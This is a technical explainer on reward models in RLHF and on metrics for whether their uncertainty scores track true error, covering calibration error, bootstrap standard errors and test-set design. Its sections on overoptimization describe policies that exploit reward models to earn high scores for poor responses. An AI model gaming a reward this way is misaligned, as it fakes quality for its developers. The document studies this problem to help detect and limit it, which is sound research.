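# Metrics for whether reward-model uncertainty tracks true error

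## Reward models, their uncertainty, and what counts as an error

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. This number, the reward, is meant to reflect how good people would judge the response to be. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People first judge a collection of responses, often tens of thousands, and the reward model learns to imitate their judgments. A language model, called the policy, is then trained to produce responses that earn a high reward. Using a reward model is faster and costs less than having people judge those responses.

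The imitation is imperfect, and the predicted reward alone doesn't show where it fails. Some reward models therefore come with an uncertainty score, which is any number attached to a prediction that should be higher where the prediction is less reliable. Testing whether the score is in fact higher where the model is wrong requires deciding what "wrong" means, and reasonable definitions conflict more often than one might expect.

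### Learning rewards from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, because people often find it easier to choose between options than to supply labelled data (Gleave and Irving, 2022, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*). Each comparison consists of a prompt, the response a person chose and the response they rejected. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights to fit the comparisons.

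The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It makes the chance that people prefer response A to response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which here is the preference probability. The model's confidence is the larger of the two probabilities for a pair (A over B, or B over A), so it lies between 0.5 and 1.

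Suppose A has a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that people prefer A with probability 0.77. The training penalty for a comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the response that the person chose. The penalty is 0.26 if the person chose A and 1.46 if the person chose B. Training lowers the average penalty over all comparisons.

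Adding 5 to both rewards gives A 7.0 and B 5.8, but the difference is still 1.2 and the preference probability is still 0.77. More generally, if $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $C(x)$ is a constant that can differ between prompts, then $r'$ and $r$ give identical probabilities for every pair of responses to the same prompt. Comparisons therefore determine the differences between rewards for a prompt, but not their absolute level.

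The offsets matter when scores are compared across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used reward models to select the best 30 percent from a pool of responses to 378 prompts. People had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score on other responses to the same prompt, which left the rankings within each prompt unchanged. Yet for the three models trained on pairwise preferences, between 38 and 50 percent of the selected responses changed, and their average helpfulness fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points. The offsets in those models therefore carried information about quality, even though the Bradley-Terry penalty does not depend on them.

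This problem is worse for uncertainty. If one reward model gives responses A and B rewards of 2.0 and 0.8, and another gives them 7.0 and 5.8, the models agree perfectly about people's preferences, but the standard deviation of their rewards for A is about 3.5. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu et al., 2025) concludes that uncertainty about a single response's reward is ill-defined when the training data are comparisons, and models the difference between two responses instead. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) keeps single rewards but adds a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. For a difference of 1.2, the penalty is smallest when the rewards are +0.6 and −0.6, so both models in the example would move towards those values. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models,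 adopts this fix and describes it as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that reward differences also varied substantially across ten reward models trained on the same data, so offsets do not explain all disagreement.

### Kinds of uncertainty score

These scores are subject to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in human judgments. If half of people prefer a terse answer and half prefer a long one, no amount of data will make the next person's choice predictable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would remove it. A reward model trained only on English data has a lot of epistemic uncertainty when it scores a response in Japanese.

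The easiest uncertainty score to obtain is the reward margin, the distance between the two rewards of a pair, because any ordinary reward model already provides it. A small margin means a confidence near 0.5. The margin does not separate disagreement among people from the model's own ignorance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin, but a model that cannot tell which response is better may also give a small margin. The margin also does not show how uncertain the rewards themselves are. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a single reward per response cannot provide this information.

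An ensemble can pull the two apart. Here developers train several reward models that differ in their random starting weights, and sometimes in their sample of the data, and take the spread of the outputs as the score. Imagine a pair on which every member gives a preference probability of 0.5, and another on which half the members give 0.1 and half give 0.9. The average is 0.5 both times, so the averaged confidence is the same. The variance of the predicted label is 0.25 both times as well, but it splits differently:

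$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(p_\theta\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

where $Y$ is the label, θ stands for the member and $p_\theta$ for its probability. For the first pair the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part 0.25. For the second they are 0.16 and 0.09.

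In practice, disagreement among ensemble members measures epistemic uncertainty only to the extent that the members can differ, and members that start from the same pretrained language model are fairly similar. Eisenstein and colleagues found that models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than models from the same run. Even so, the members of their ensembles sometimes made the same mistake, such as all giving a high reward to a long-winded reply that did not answer the question, so an ensemble can have low disagreement and still have a large error.

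A Bayesian last layer gets an epistemic score out of one model. It treats the weights of the final layer as uncertain and asks which other weights would fit the comparisons nearly as well. The usual shortcut, the Laplace approximation, puts a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, wide in directions where the fit barely changes and narrow where it changes fast. The uncertainty of a reward is then

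$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

where $z$ is the list of features that the network computes for the prompt and response, and $H$ sums up the training comparisons. The score is large when $z$ points in a direction that the comparisons hardly covered. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, apply the same approximation to small trainable matrices inside the network, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) includes a version that draws samples of last-layer weights in place of the bell curve.

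The offset problem can return here. In the version that *RewardUQ* uses, $H$ contains only the differences between the features of two responses, so a feature that depends on the prompt alone cancels out. The comparisons therefore never reduce the uncertainty about that feature's weight. This uncertainty inflates $u$ for a single response without affecting any preference. Using the difference $z_A - z_B$ in the formula avoids this. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) builds its matrix from the features of each response separately. It also proves that, with high probability, the distance between estimated and true reward is at most a multiple of such a score plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and gives only an upper bound, so the error may be zero even where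 the score is high.

Other reward models output a variance along with the reward. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, train one on numerical ratings of responses and treat the predicted variance as aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they train three such models and take the largest difference between their rewards. They also use the largest variance that any of the three predicts as a score that should capture both kinds of uncertainty.

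Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of predicted variance. If each reward follows a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged. The ranking of responses by standard deviation also stays the same, but the size of the standard deviation is arbitrary, so a rule that subtracts the variance from the mean gives different results at different scales. To fix the scale, they add labels for whether the quality of some responses exceeds a low threshold and a high threshold. Together, these labels determine both the mean and the standard deviation.

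Learned variance can also mix uncertainty from inconsistent labels with uncertainty from unfamiliar inputs. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, learn means and variances from comparisons and give each response an uncertainty score based on how much its bell curve overlaps with those of other responses. When they flipped a share of the training labels, the score rose until the share reached about half and then fell, as expected if it tracks inconsistent labelling. The score was also 48 to 110 percent higher on unfamiliar material such as legal questions and Japanese text. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether inconsistent labels or unfamiliar material caused it.

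The last kind of score is the width of an interval around the reward. *RewardUQ* forms intervals by adding and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from an ensemble or a Bayesian layer, so their width, like the standard deviation, reflects epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model that predicts quantiles of the reward, the values below which a tenth, two tenths and so on of the rewards should fall. A held-out set then determines how many of the slices between quantiles the interval must include to contain the true reward in, say, 90 percent of cases. The width reflects both the spread of observed rewards and the model's misses on the held-out set, so it too mixes the two sorts of uncertainty. The basic guarantee holds on average over all cases, so intervals can be too narrow on hard responses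 and too wide on easy ones. It also requires new responses to resemble the held-out ones, which they do less and less as the policy trains.

Researchers disagree about whether the reward itself has aleatoric uncertainty. *RewardUQ* assumes that each response has one fixed true reward and that all the randomness is in people's choices, so uncertainty about a reward can only be epistemic. Lou and colleagues assume that the reward itself varies from person to person and from moment to moment. Predicting an aleatoric variance for the reward therefore makes sense only under Lou and colleagues' assumption.

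### Wrong choice, wrong probability, wrong reward

In the earlier pair, with rewards 2.0 for A and 0.8 for B, suppose 60 percent of people prefer A. The model then ranks the pair correctly, since its choice matches the majority's, but its probability of 0.77 is too high by 0.17. Suppose a more trusted scorer, on the same scale, also gives A 1.2 and B 0.8. That difference of 0.4 matches the 60 percent. The model's reward for B is then exactly right, and its reward for A is too high by 0.8.

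If 51 percent of people prefer B and the model predicts 49 percent, its choice is wrong even though its probability is nearly correct. If a model's reward for every response to a prompt is 3 too high, all its choices and probabilities for that prompt can still be right.

Most benchmarks count an error when the reward model chooses the wrong response of a pair. Two metrics measure whether uncertainty is higher on such errors. Error-detection AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The risk–coverage curve shows the error rate among the cases that remain when the model withholds its most uncertain predictions. Both metrics need a right answer for each pair, and a single person's choice is an unreliable basis for one. In the example, a model that gave exactly 0.6 would still disagree with 40 percent of individual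 judges.

Calibration error is the average distance between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Computing it requires groups of pairs, since a single pair with a single label has no frequency. It evaluates the preference probability itself, so an ensemble's spread or an interval's width doesn't affect it unless that score is converted into a probability. Gleave and Irving measured the error in predicted probabilities pair by pair. They used a reward model trained on the full human data as an oracle, sampled training labels from its probabilities, and measured how far an ensemble's predicted probability was from the oracle's on each pair.

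Judging whether a reward is wrong requires a gold reward, the more trusted score or label that a test treats as truth. The gold-reward gap is the difference between the reward model's score and the gold reward once both are on a common scale. The corresponding metric is the rank correlation between the uncertainty score and the size of this gap. Scores need adjusting to reach a common scale because their offsets are arbitrary. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the gold standard for smaller ones. They shifted every model's scores so that the average reward was zero for responses from the policy before it was trained against any reward model.

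### What people want the uncertainty for

Which error matters depends on how the reward model is used, and the most common uses involve optimization. The simplest form is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning optimizes harder, by changing the policy itself. Both methods favour good responses, but also responses that the reward model overrates. Overoptimization means raising the reward model's score until the gold reward levels off or falls. In an extreme case from Yang and colleagues, an overoptimized policy was asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, and it produced repetitive text about ensuring quality and integrity. The reward model scored this response 7.1, and the gold reward model scored it −0.9.

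Uncertainty scores have four main uses, and the results vary a good deal. During reinforcement learning, developers subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each reward, so that the policy gains less from responses whose high scores are doubtful. When selecting among n responses, they apply the same subtraction to each candidate before picking the one with the highest score. They also send pairs with high uncertainty to a slower, better judge. Xu and colleagues use only an epistemic score for this, reasoning that a better judge cannot do much about pairs on which people truly differ. Finally, developers use uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label next, favoring those from which the model has most to learn. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) does this with a Laplace approximation on the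 reward model's last layer.

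## Setting up the test: which responses, which truth, which unit

These uses expose the reward model to different responses. Choosing which comparisons to label next mostly involves ordinary responses, while reinforcement learning involves responses the policy has learned to write because they score well. An uncertainty score can work on ordinary responses and fail on high-scoring ones, so a test's result depends on which responses it includes. It also depends on what the tester treats as truth and whether they count pairs, single responses or prompts.

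### Where the responses come from

The easiest test set to obtain is a portion of the reward model's comparison data held out from training. Gao and colleagues, for instance, held out 10,000 of their 100,000 comparisons. These pairs come from the same policy and the same judge as the training data, so they test uncertainty only on similar examples.

Public benchmarks use prompts and responses collected elsewhere. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 prompts, about 70 percent of them unpublished questions from real users, and responses from 20 language models and some human writers. On most prompts the reward model must pick the one good response out of four. The researchers created some of the bad responses deliberately, by telling a model to insert subtle factual errors or by having it answer a slightly altered prompt. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024)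 argue in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that planted errors look different from the ones models make on their own. If so, an uncertainty score that catches planted errors could still miss natural ones.

Neither kind of test set covers the responses on which overoptimization happens. Suppose a held-out set has two random responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Best-of-1,000 would select a response from roughly the top thousandth by reward, and only about two of the 2,000 responses in the test set would rank that high. The reward model could overrate every such response with low uncertainty, and no average over the 1,000 pairs would reveal it.

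Reinforcement learning can go further and produce responses that the original policy would almost never write. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) illustrates this with a toy problem in which each "response" is a point on a plane. Ackermann and colleagues measured how often the reward model and the true reward agreed about pairs drawn from the current policy. Agreement was high at first but fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then dropped.

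They also argue that more data from the original policy would not solve this. If the reward model is too simple to match the true reward everywhere, the best fit to the original policy's responses is generally not the best fit to later ones. With enough data, all members of an ensemble could settle on the same fit, and their disagreement would vanish while the error on later responses remained. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats the mismatch as a separate term in its bound on error, and concludes that comparisons closer to the policy's current responses can reduce it.

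A test relevant to overoptimization needs samples from the policy being optimized, preferably at several stages of training. The policy should also have trained against the reward model under test, since a policy trained against another model may never produce the responses that this one scores wrongly. For best-of-n, testers can draw a large pool of responses once and simulate every smaller n from it, but the pool can take a lot of computing. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and generating and scoring them took about 700 hours of computing on A100 chips.

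*RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning and tests on the original RewardBench, on the grounds that training results depend on many factors besides the quality of the uncertainty estimates. That is a good reason not to judge an uncertainty score by the final policy alone. But testers can also take responses from a partly trained policy, obtain gold rewards for them and compute the same metrics as on a benchmark, without evaluating the training run.

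### What counts as the truth

People cannot label millions of responses, so large tests usually treat the scores of a larger reward model, called the gold model, as the truth. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to evaluate reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, on 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. Because a gold model scores every response, all the metrics can be computed. The higher score identifies the right choice in a pair, the sigmoid of the difference gives a preference probability, and the scores themselves give the gold-reward gap. Aouad and colleagues measured each gain relative to the average reward for the same prompt, which also removes the offsets between prompts.

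The preference probabilities need some care, because researchers turn gold rewards into training labels in different ways:

- Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. A tiny difference and a huge one then produce the same label, so they had to rescale the trained models' scores afterwards using the gold model's probabilities.
- Coste and colleagues flipped 25 percent of the labels in some experiments to imitate disagreement between people. If the flips are random, the correct preference probability is 0.75 for every pair, however close or lopsided.
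- Aouad and colleagues, in their experiments with noise, drew each label from the gold model's Bradley-Terry probability. About a third of the labels (33.6 percent) then went against the gold ranking, and close pairs were the likeliest to do so.

A reward model that is well calibrated for one labeling scheme will look miscalibrated under another, so a calibration test should use labels generated the same way as the training labels. A gold model can also make the same mistakes as the reward model being tested, and the test then counts those mistakes as correct.

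Human votes don't require a second model, but a few votes per pair give only a rough estimate of preference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes two datasets with several votes per pair. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. In 24 percent of HelpSteer2's pairs, annotators picked different winners and at least one had a clear preference. The majority vote supplies the correct choice for most pairs, and the share of votes for each response gives a preference frequency. With four votes, that frequency can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. If people are evenly divided, its standard error is 25 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points takes 100 votes per pair. Gao and colleagues used a gold model partly because accurate preference probabilities require so many labels.

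With one vote per pair, testers can check calibration only for groups of pairs, and they can't tell whether the reward model was wrong on a particular pair or the voter was in the minority. Votes also provide little information about the gold-reward gap. In principle, inverting the sigmoid turns a 60 percent preference into a reward difference of 0.41, but a unanimous vote would give an infinite difference.

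The remaining option is a programmatic check, which passes or fails a response by running its code against tests or comparing its final answer with a known solution. In a pair with one pass and one fail, the response that passes is the right choice. There is no gold-reward gap, because a pass has no position on the reward scale. If the reward model gives a passing response 2.0, the check can't show whether that score is too high. Calibration also means something different here, because the check measures correctness, while a reward model trained on human choices predicts what people prefer, and people sometimes prefer a well-written wrong answer.

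| Truth | Right or wrong choice (for error-detection AUROC and risk–coverage) | Preference frequency (for calibration error) | Gold-reward gap (for rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Yes | Yes, if its own probabilities are sound | Yes |
| Several votes per pair | Yes, by majority | Yes, but coarse | Only roughly |
| One vote per pair | Yes, but minority votes count as truth | Only for groups of pairs | No |
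| Programmatic check | Yes, if one response passes and one fails | Only for groups, and of correctness | No |

### A concrete case: Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick and colleagues released a dataset, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), that has one part with human votes and one with programmatic checks.

The human part of PPE comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers sampled 50,000 of these contests so that 20 popular models appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then drew 16,038 pairs from the rest, with votes from 6,120 people and prompts in more than 121 languages. Each pair has one vote, and the researchers leave out ties when they compute accuracy. The data therefore support error-detection AUROC, risk–coverage curves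 and calibration over groups of pairs. PPE's "confidence" metrics concern the ranking of the 20 models, so they do not test whether a reward model's confidence in a single pair is justified.

For the correctness part, Frick and colleagues took problems from five existing benchmarks that cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. Four models from 2024 (small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Claude 3 and GPT-4o) each answered up to 500 prompts per benchmark, 32 times per prompt. The benchmarks' own checking programs marked each response correct or incorrect. The team dropped prompts whose 32 responses were all correct or all incorrect and, with a few exceptions, those with fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent correct. They then sampled up to 128 of the remaining prompts per model and benchmark, which left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses. They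 also drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response, for 12,775 pairs.

These errors arose naturally, which is an advantage over planted errors. But none of the four models was trained against the reward models under test, so the only optimization in the data is best-of-32 sampling. Frick and colleagues argue that 32 draws shift the responses about as far as reinforcement learning does, as measured by KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). This argument is weak, because Gao and colleagues found that the same amount of optimization produces very different KL divergence under best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two. Still, 32 draws were enough for many reward models to be overoptimized on the coding problems, so the data reach the start of the range that matters for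 this test.

### Pairs, responses or prompts

The unit of the test should match the error being measured. A choice between two responses is right or wrong for the pair as a whole, so each pair needs a single uncertainty score. Methods that give each response its own interval need a rule for combining the two intervals. *RewardUQ*, for example, counts a prediction as confident if the intervals do not overlap. The gold-reward gap is measured on single responses, once the tester has removed the offsets. In best-of-n, the natural unit is the prompt, since each prompt yields one selected response.

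When single responses have correctness labels, two kinds of AUROC are easy to confuse. Frick and colleagues report an AUROC for how well the reward separates correct from incorrect responses. Error-detection AUROC measures how well the uncertainty score detects the reward model's errors. A reward model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Whatever the unit, results for the same prompt are related. If a reward model falls for a common wrong answer to a maths problem, it may get all five pairs for that problem wrong. Treating them as five independent pieces of evidence makes the results look too precise. When every prompt has $m$ pairs, the correct standard error is approximately

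$$\text{SE} = \text{SE}_{\text{naive}} \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the results for two pairs from the same prompt. Take PPE's 12,775 pairs and an accuracy of 70 percent. The naive standard error is 0.41 percentage points. If ρ is 0.5, the correct one is 0.70 points, and even an unlimited number of pairs per prompt would only lower it to 0.64. More prompts help much more than more pairs.

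The effect can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed the naive and correct standard errors for Anthropic models on three language-model tests. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. On another reading test, it was only 10 percent larger.

Miller considers a formula sufficient for simple averages and reserves the bootstrap, a resampling method, for more complicated statistics. Error-detection AUROC, AURC (the area under the risk–coverage curve) and rank correlation are complicated in this sense. For PPE, the bootstrap would work like this:

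1. Draw 2,555 prompts at random from the 2,555, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the pairs or responses that belong to each drawn prompt.
3. Compute the metric on this new dataset.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results as the confidence interval.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups in this way. The prompts for PPE's four models were drawn separately, so the same problem can appear with responses from more than one model, and those responses should stay in the same group. In the human part, each person cast 2.6 votes on average, and one person's votes may be related too. Resampling prompts does not show how much the metric would change if the developers trained the reward model again, which only repeated training runs can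 show.

Comparisons between two uncertainty methods should use the same prompts. Some prompts are harder for both methods, and this shared variation cancels out when the tester computes both metrics on each resampled dataset and records the difference. If two AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.02 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.013, compared with 0.028 for two separate test sets of the same size. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to more than two systems.

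Where possible, the tester should also compare the methods on the same predictions. An ensemble and a Bayesian last layer usually produce different rewards and make different mistakes, as they do in *RewardUQ*. If the ensemble gets a higher AUROC, its uncertainty may be better, or its mistakes may be easier to spot. A cleaner test fixes one set of choices, such as those of the ensemble's average reward, and measures how well each uncertainty score identifies the wrong ones. This is easy to do with the margin and the spread of a single ensemble. If a method can't be separated from its own rewards, the tester should at least report the error rates alongside the metric.

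### An example with 1,000 pairs

This example uses invented numbers, which later sections reuse. A reward model judges 1,000 response pairs, each from a different prompt and with one label that counts as the truth. Its confidence takes only five values, with 200 pairs at each.

| Confidence | Pairs | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 200 | 110 | 90 | 55% |
| 0.65 | 200 | 124 | 76 | 62% |
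| 0.75 | 200 | 138 | 62 | 69% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 156 | 44 | 78% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 172 | 28 | 86% |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% |

The accuracy is 70 percent, with a standard error of 1.4 points. If the pairs came from only 200 prompts, with five pairs each and a ρ of 0.5, the standard error would be 2.5 points. The uncertainty score is one minus the confidence, so it runs from 0.45 in the top row to 0.05 at a confidence of 0.95. The model's accuracy rises with its confidence, but is lower than its confidence in four of the five groups.

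## Measuring calibration error for preference probabilities

In that example, the reward model was right only 86 percent of the time when its confidence was 0.95. Calibration error measures gaps like this one. A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level $c$, the choices it makes with confidence $c$ are right in a share $c$ of cases:

$$P(\text{choice is right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

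*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that choose among fixed options, stresses that this definition doesn't establish whether any single answer is correct. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 0.95 confidence, one in twenty is wrong, and calibration doesn't show which one.

### Expected calibration error

The usual estimate is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of right choices in each bin, and averages the gaps:

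$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{share right}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\big|$$

where $n$ is the number of predictions and $n_m$ the number in bin $m$.

In the example, each confidence level forms a bin with a fifth of the pairs. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0, 0.03, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09, so the ECE is 0.05, meaning the model's confidence is off by five percentage points on average. The gap is nine points in the highest-confidence bin, where users have the most reason to trust the model.

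The formula uses the size of each gap but not its direction, so a model that was underconfident by the same amounts would also have an ECE of 0.05. Testers therefore usually add a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The example model's points fall further below it as confidence rises, which indicates overconfidence. Wrong labels shift both the ECE and the diagram, because both are calculated as if the labels were correct.

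### Entering every pair in both orders

Confidence doesn't depend on which response comes first. But calibration software often expects a probability and a label of 0 or 1, so a tester may supply the probability that response A wins and whether it did. The order then matters a lot, because many preference datasets list the preferred response first.

Suppose a tester enters the 1,000 pairs this way. Every label is 1, so the observed frequency in every bin is 1, and each gap is one minus the probability the model gave to the preferred response. Of the 200 pairs with a confidence of 0.95, the 172 that the model ranked correctly enter at 0.95 with a gap of 0.05, and the 28 that it ranked incorrectly enter at 0.05 with a gap of 0.95. Over all pairs, the ECE is 0.37 instead of 0.05. A perfectly calibrated model with the same five confidence levels would score 0.34, so this ECE barely depends on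 calibration.

*RewardUQ* avoids this by entering each pair a second time, with the responses swapped and the label reversed. This adds no assumption, since "A wins with probability 0.95" and "B wins with probability 0.05" are the same prediction. The bin at 0.95 now has 172 wins and 28 losses, a win rate of 86 percent, and the ECE is 0.05 again. Shuffling the order of the responses within each pair would also remove the bias, but the result would depend on the shuffle.

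The second copies contain no new information. The bin at 0.05 mirrors the bin at 0.95 and has the same gap, so standard errors should still be based on 1,000 pairs, not 2,000. The number of bins should also be even. With an odd number, the middle bin contains both copies of every pair near 0.5, so its average prediction and observed frequency are both exactly 0.5, which hides any miscalibration there. With 15 equal-width bins, this affects every pair with a confidence below 0.53.

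The order of the two options in each comparison can affect a reliability diagram. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compares movement sequences of simulated robots, and its dataset always puts the preferred sequence second, so every label is 1. The paper gives this as the reason its diagrams cover only half of the probability range. Half is enough if a diagram plots confidence against the share of correct choices, because the other half would be a mirror image. If it instead plotted the predicted probability that the second sequence wins against how often it wins, every point would sit at a frequency of 1, whatever the model predicted. Readers therefore need to check which of the two a diagram plots.

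### Why a low ECE can mean very little

If each pair is entered in both orders, a model that answers 0.5 for every pair has an ECE of 0, because all its predictions fall into one bin and the first response is preferred in exactly half of the entries. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn in *Know What You Don't Know* that binned metrics give a perfect score to a model that always predicts the dataset average.

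A constant confidence can also bring ECE to 0 without changing the model's choices. Suppose the example model reports a confidence of 0.70 for every pair. It is right 70 percent of the time, so its ECE is 0. But its uncertainty score is the same on the 700 pairs it gets right and the 300 it gets wrong, so the score can't help anyone find its errors.

Two other scores expose this. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the label $y_i$. Log loss is the average of the penalty that most reward models minimize in training:

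$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Lower is better for both scores, and neither needs bins. Swapping the responses changes neither score, so each pair needs to appear only once. Both are proper scoring rules, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If 60 percent of people prefer A, a prediction of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.24, and any other prediction scores higher on average.

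| Predictions for the 1,000 pairs | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every pair | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| The example model's choices, all with confidence 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| The example model | 0.05 | 0.201 | 0.598 |
| The example model, with each confidence replaced by the share right at that level | 0 | 0.198 | 0.581 |

The example model has the worst ECE in the table but the second-best score on the other two metrics. As the last row shows, correcting its calibration completely would improve the Brier score by only 0.0035. Its much larger improvement over always answering 0.5 comes from separating easier pairs from harder ones, which ECE does not measure.

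The Brier score is a poor measure of calibration on its own because, as Park and colleagues note, it usually stays above zero even under perfect calibration, since the outcomes themselves remain uncertain. The two metrics can also rank methods differently. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reports the lowest ECE for its own method but the lowest Brier score for an ensemble. That comparison covers one simulated walking task with three training runs, so it is better evidence that the metrics can disagree than that either method is superior.

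Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. If the confidence in a wrong choice rises from 0.95 to 0.999, the squared error goes from 0.90 to 1.00, while the log penalty goes from 3.0 to 6.9. A single mistake at a confidence of exactly 1 makes log loss infinite. The heavier penalty is useful when rare, confident errors do the most harm, but it also lets a few mislabelled pairs dominate the average.

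A reward model trained on log loss still needs its calibration measured. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* points out that the training objective gives an incentive to report true probabilities, but this guarantees nothing about the trained model on new data. Even a well-calibrated model's uncertainty may not track its error. Gleave and Irving's ensembles were well calibrated, but their uncertainty tracked their errors only weakly.

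### Small samples and the choice of bins

ECE averages absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so random gaps never cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of 0.75 on each of the 20 pairs in a bin, it chooses correctly on 15 of them on average, but 13 or 17 would be unremarkable. The observed share of correct choices differs from 0.75 by about 0.08 on average, although the true calibration error is zero. This average gap falls to 0.024 with 200 pairs and 0.008 with 2,000.

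This bias can be as large as the calibration error being measured. A perfectly calibrated model with the example's five confidence levels would have an average ECE of about 0.02 on 1,000 pairs. On 100 pairs it would average 0.07, which is higher than the example model's 0.05 on the full set. Comparing ECEs from test sets of different sizes is therefore unreliable.

A simulation can estimate how much of an ECE could be noise. The tester keeps the model's predictions, draws a new label for each pair from the predicted probability, computes the ECE, and repeats this a thousand times. The predictions are calibrated for these simulated labels by construction, so any error is due to chance. In the example, the simulated ECEs would rarely exceed 0.04, so the measured ECE of 0.05 is probably not just noise.

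The bootstrap can't replace this step. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) notes that resampling can estimate the variance of a calibration metric but not its bias. The paper studies the bias in cases where the true calibration error is known. Binned ECE was too high in some settings and too low in others, and adding bins did not always help.

Binned calibration error comes out too low when opposite errors share a bin. Suppose half the pairs in a bin have a confidence of 0.71 and are right 81 percent of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.79 and are right 69 percent of the time. The bin's average confidence is 0.75 and its accuracy is 75 percent, so the measured gap is 0, even though confidence is off by ten points in each half. Narrower bins can expose these errors, but they contain fewer pairs, which makes the accuracy measured in each bin less reliable.

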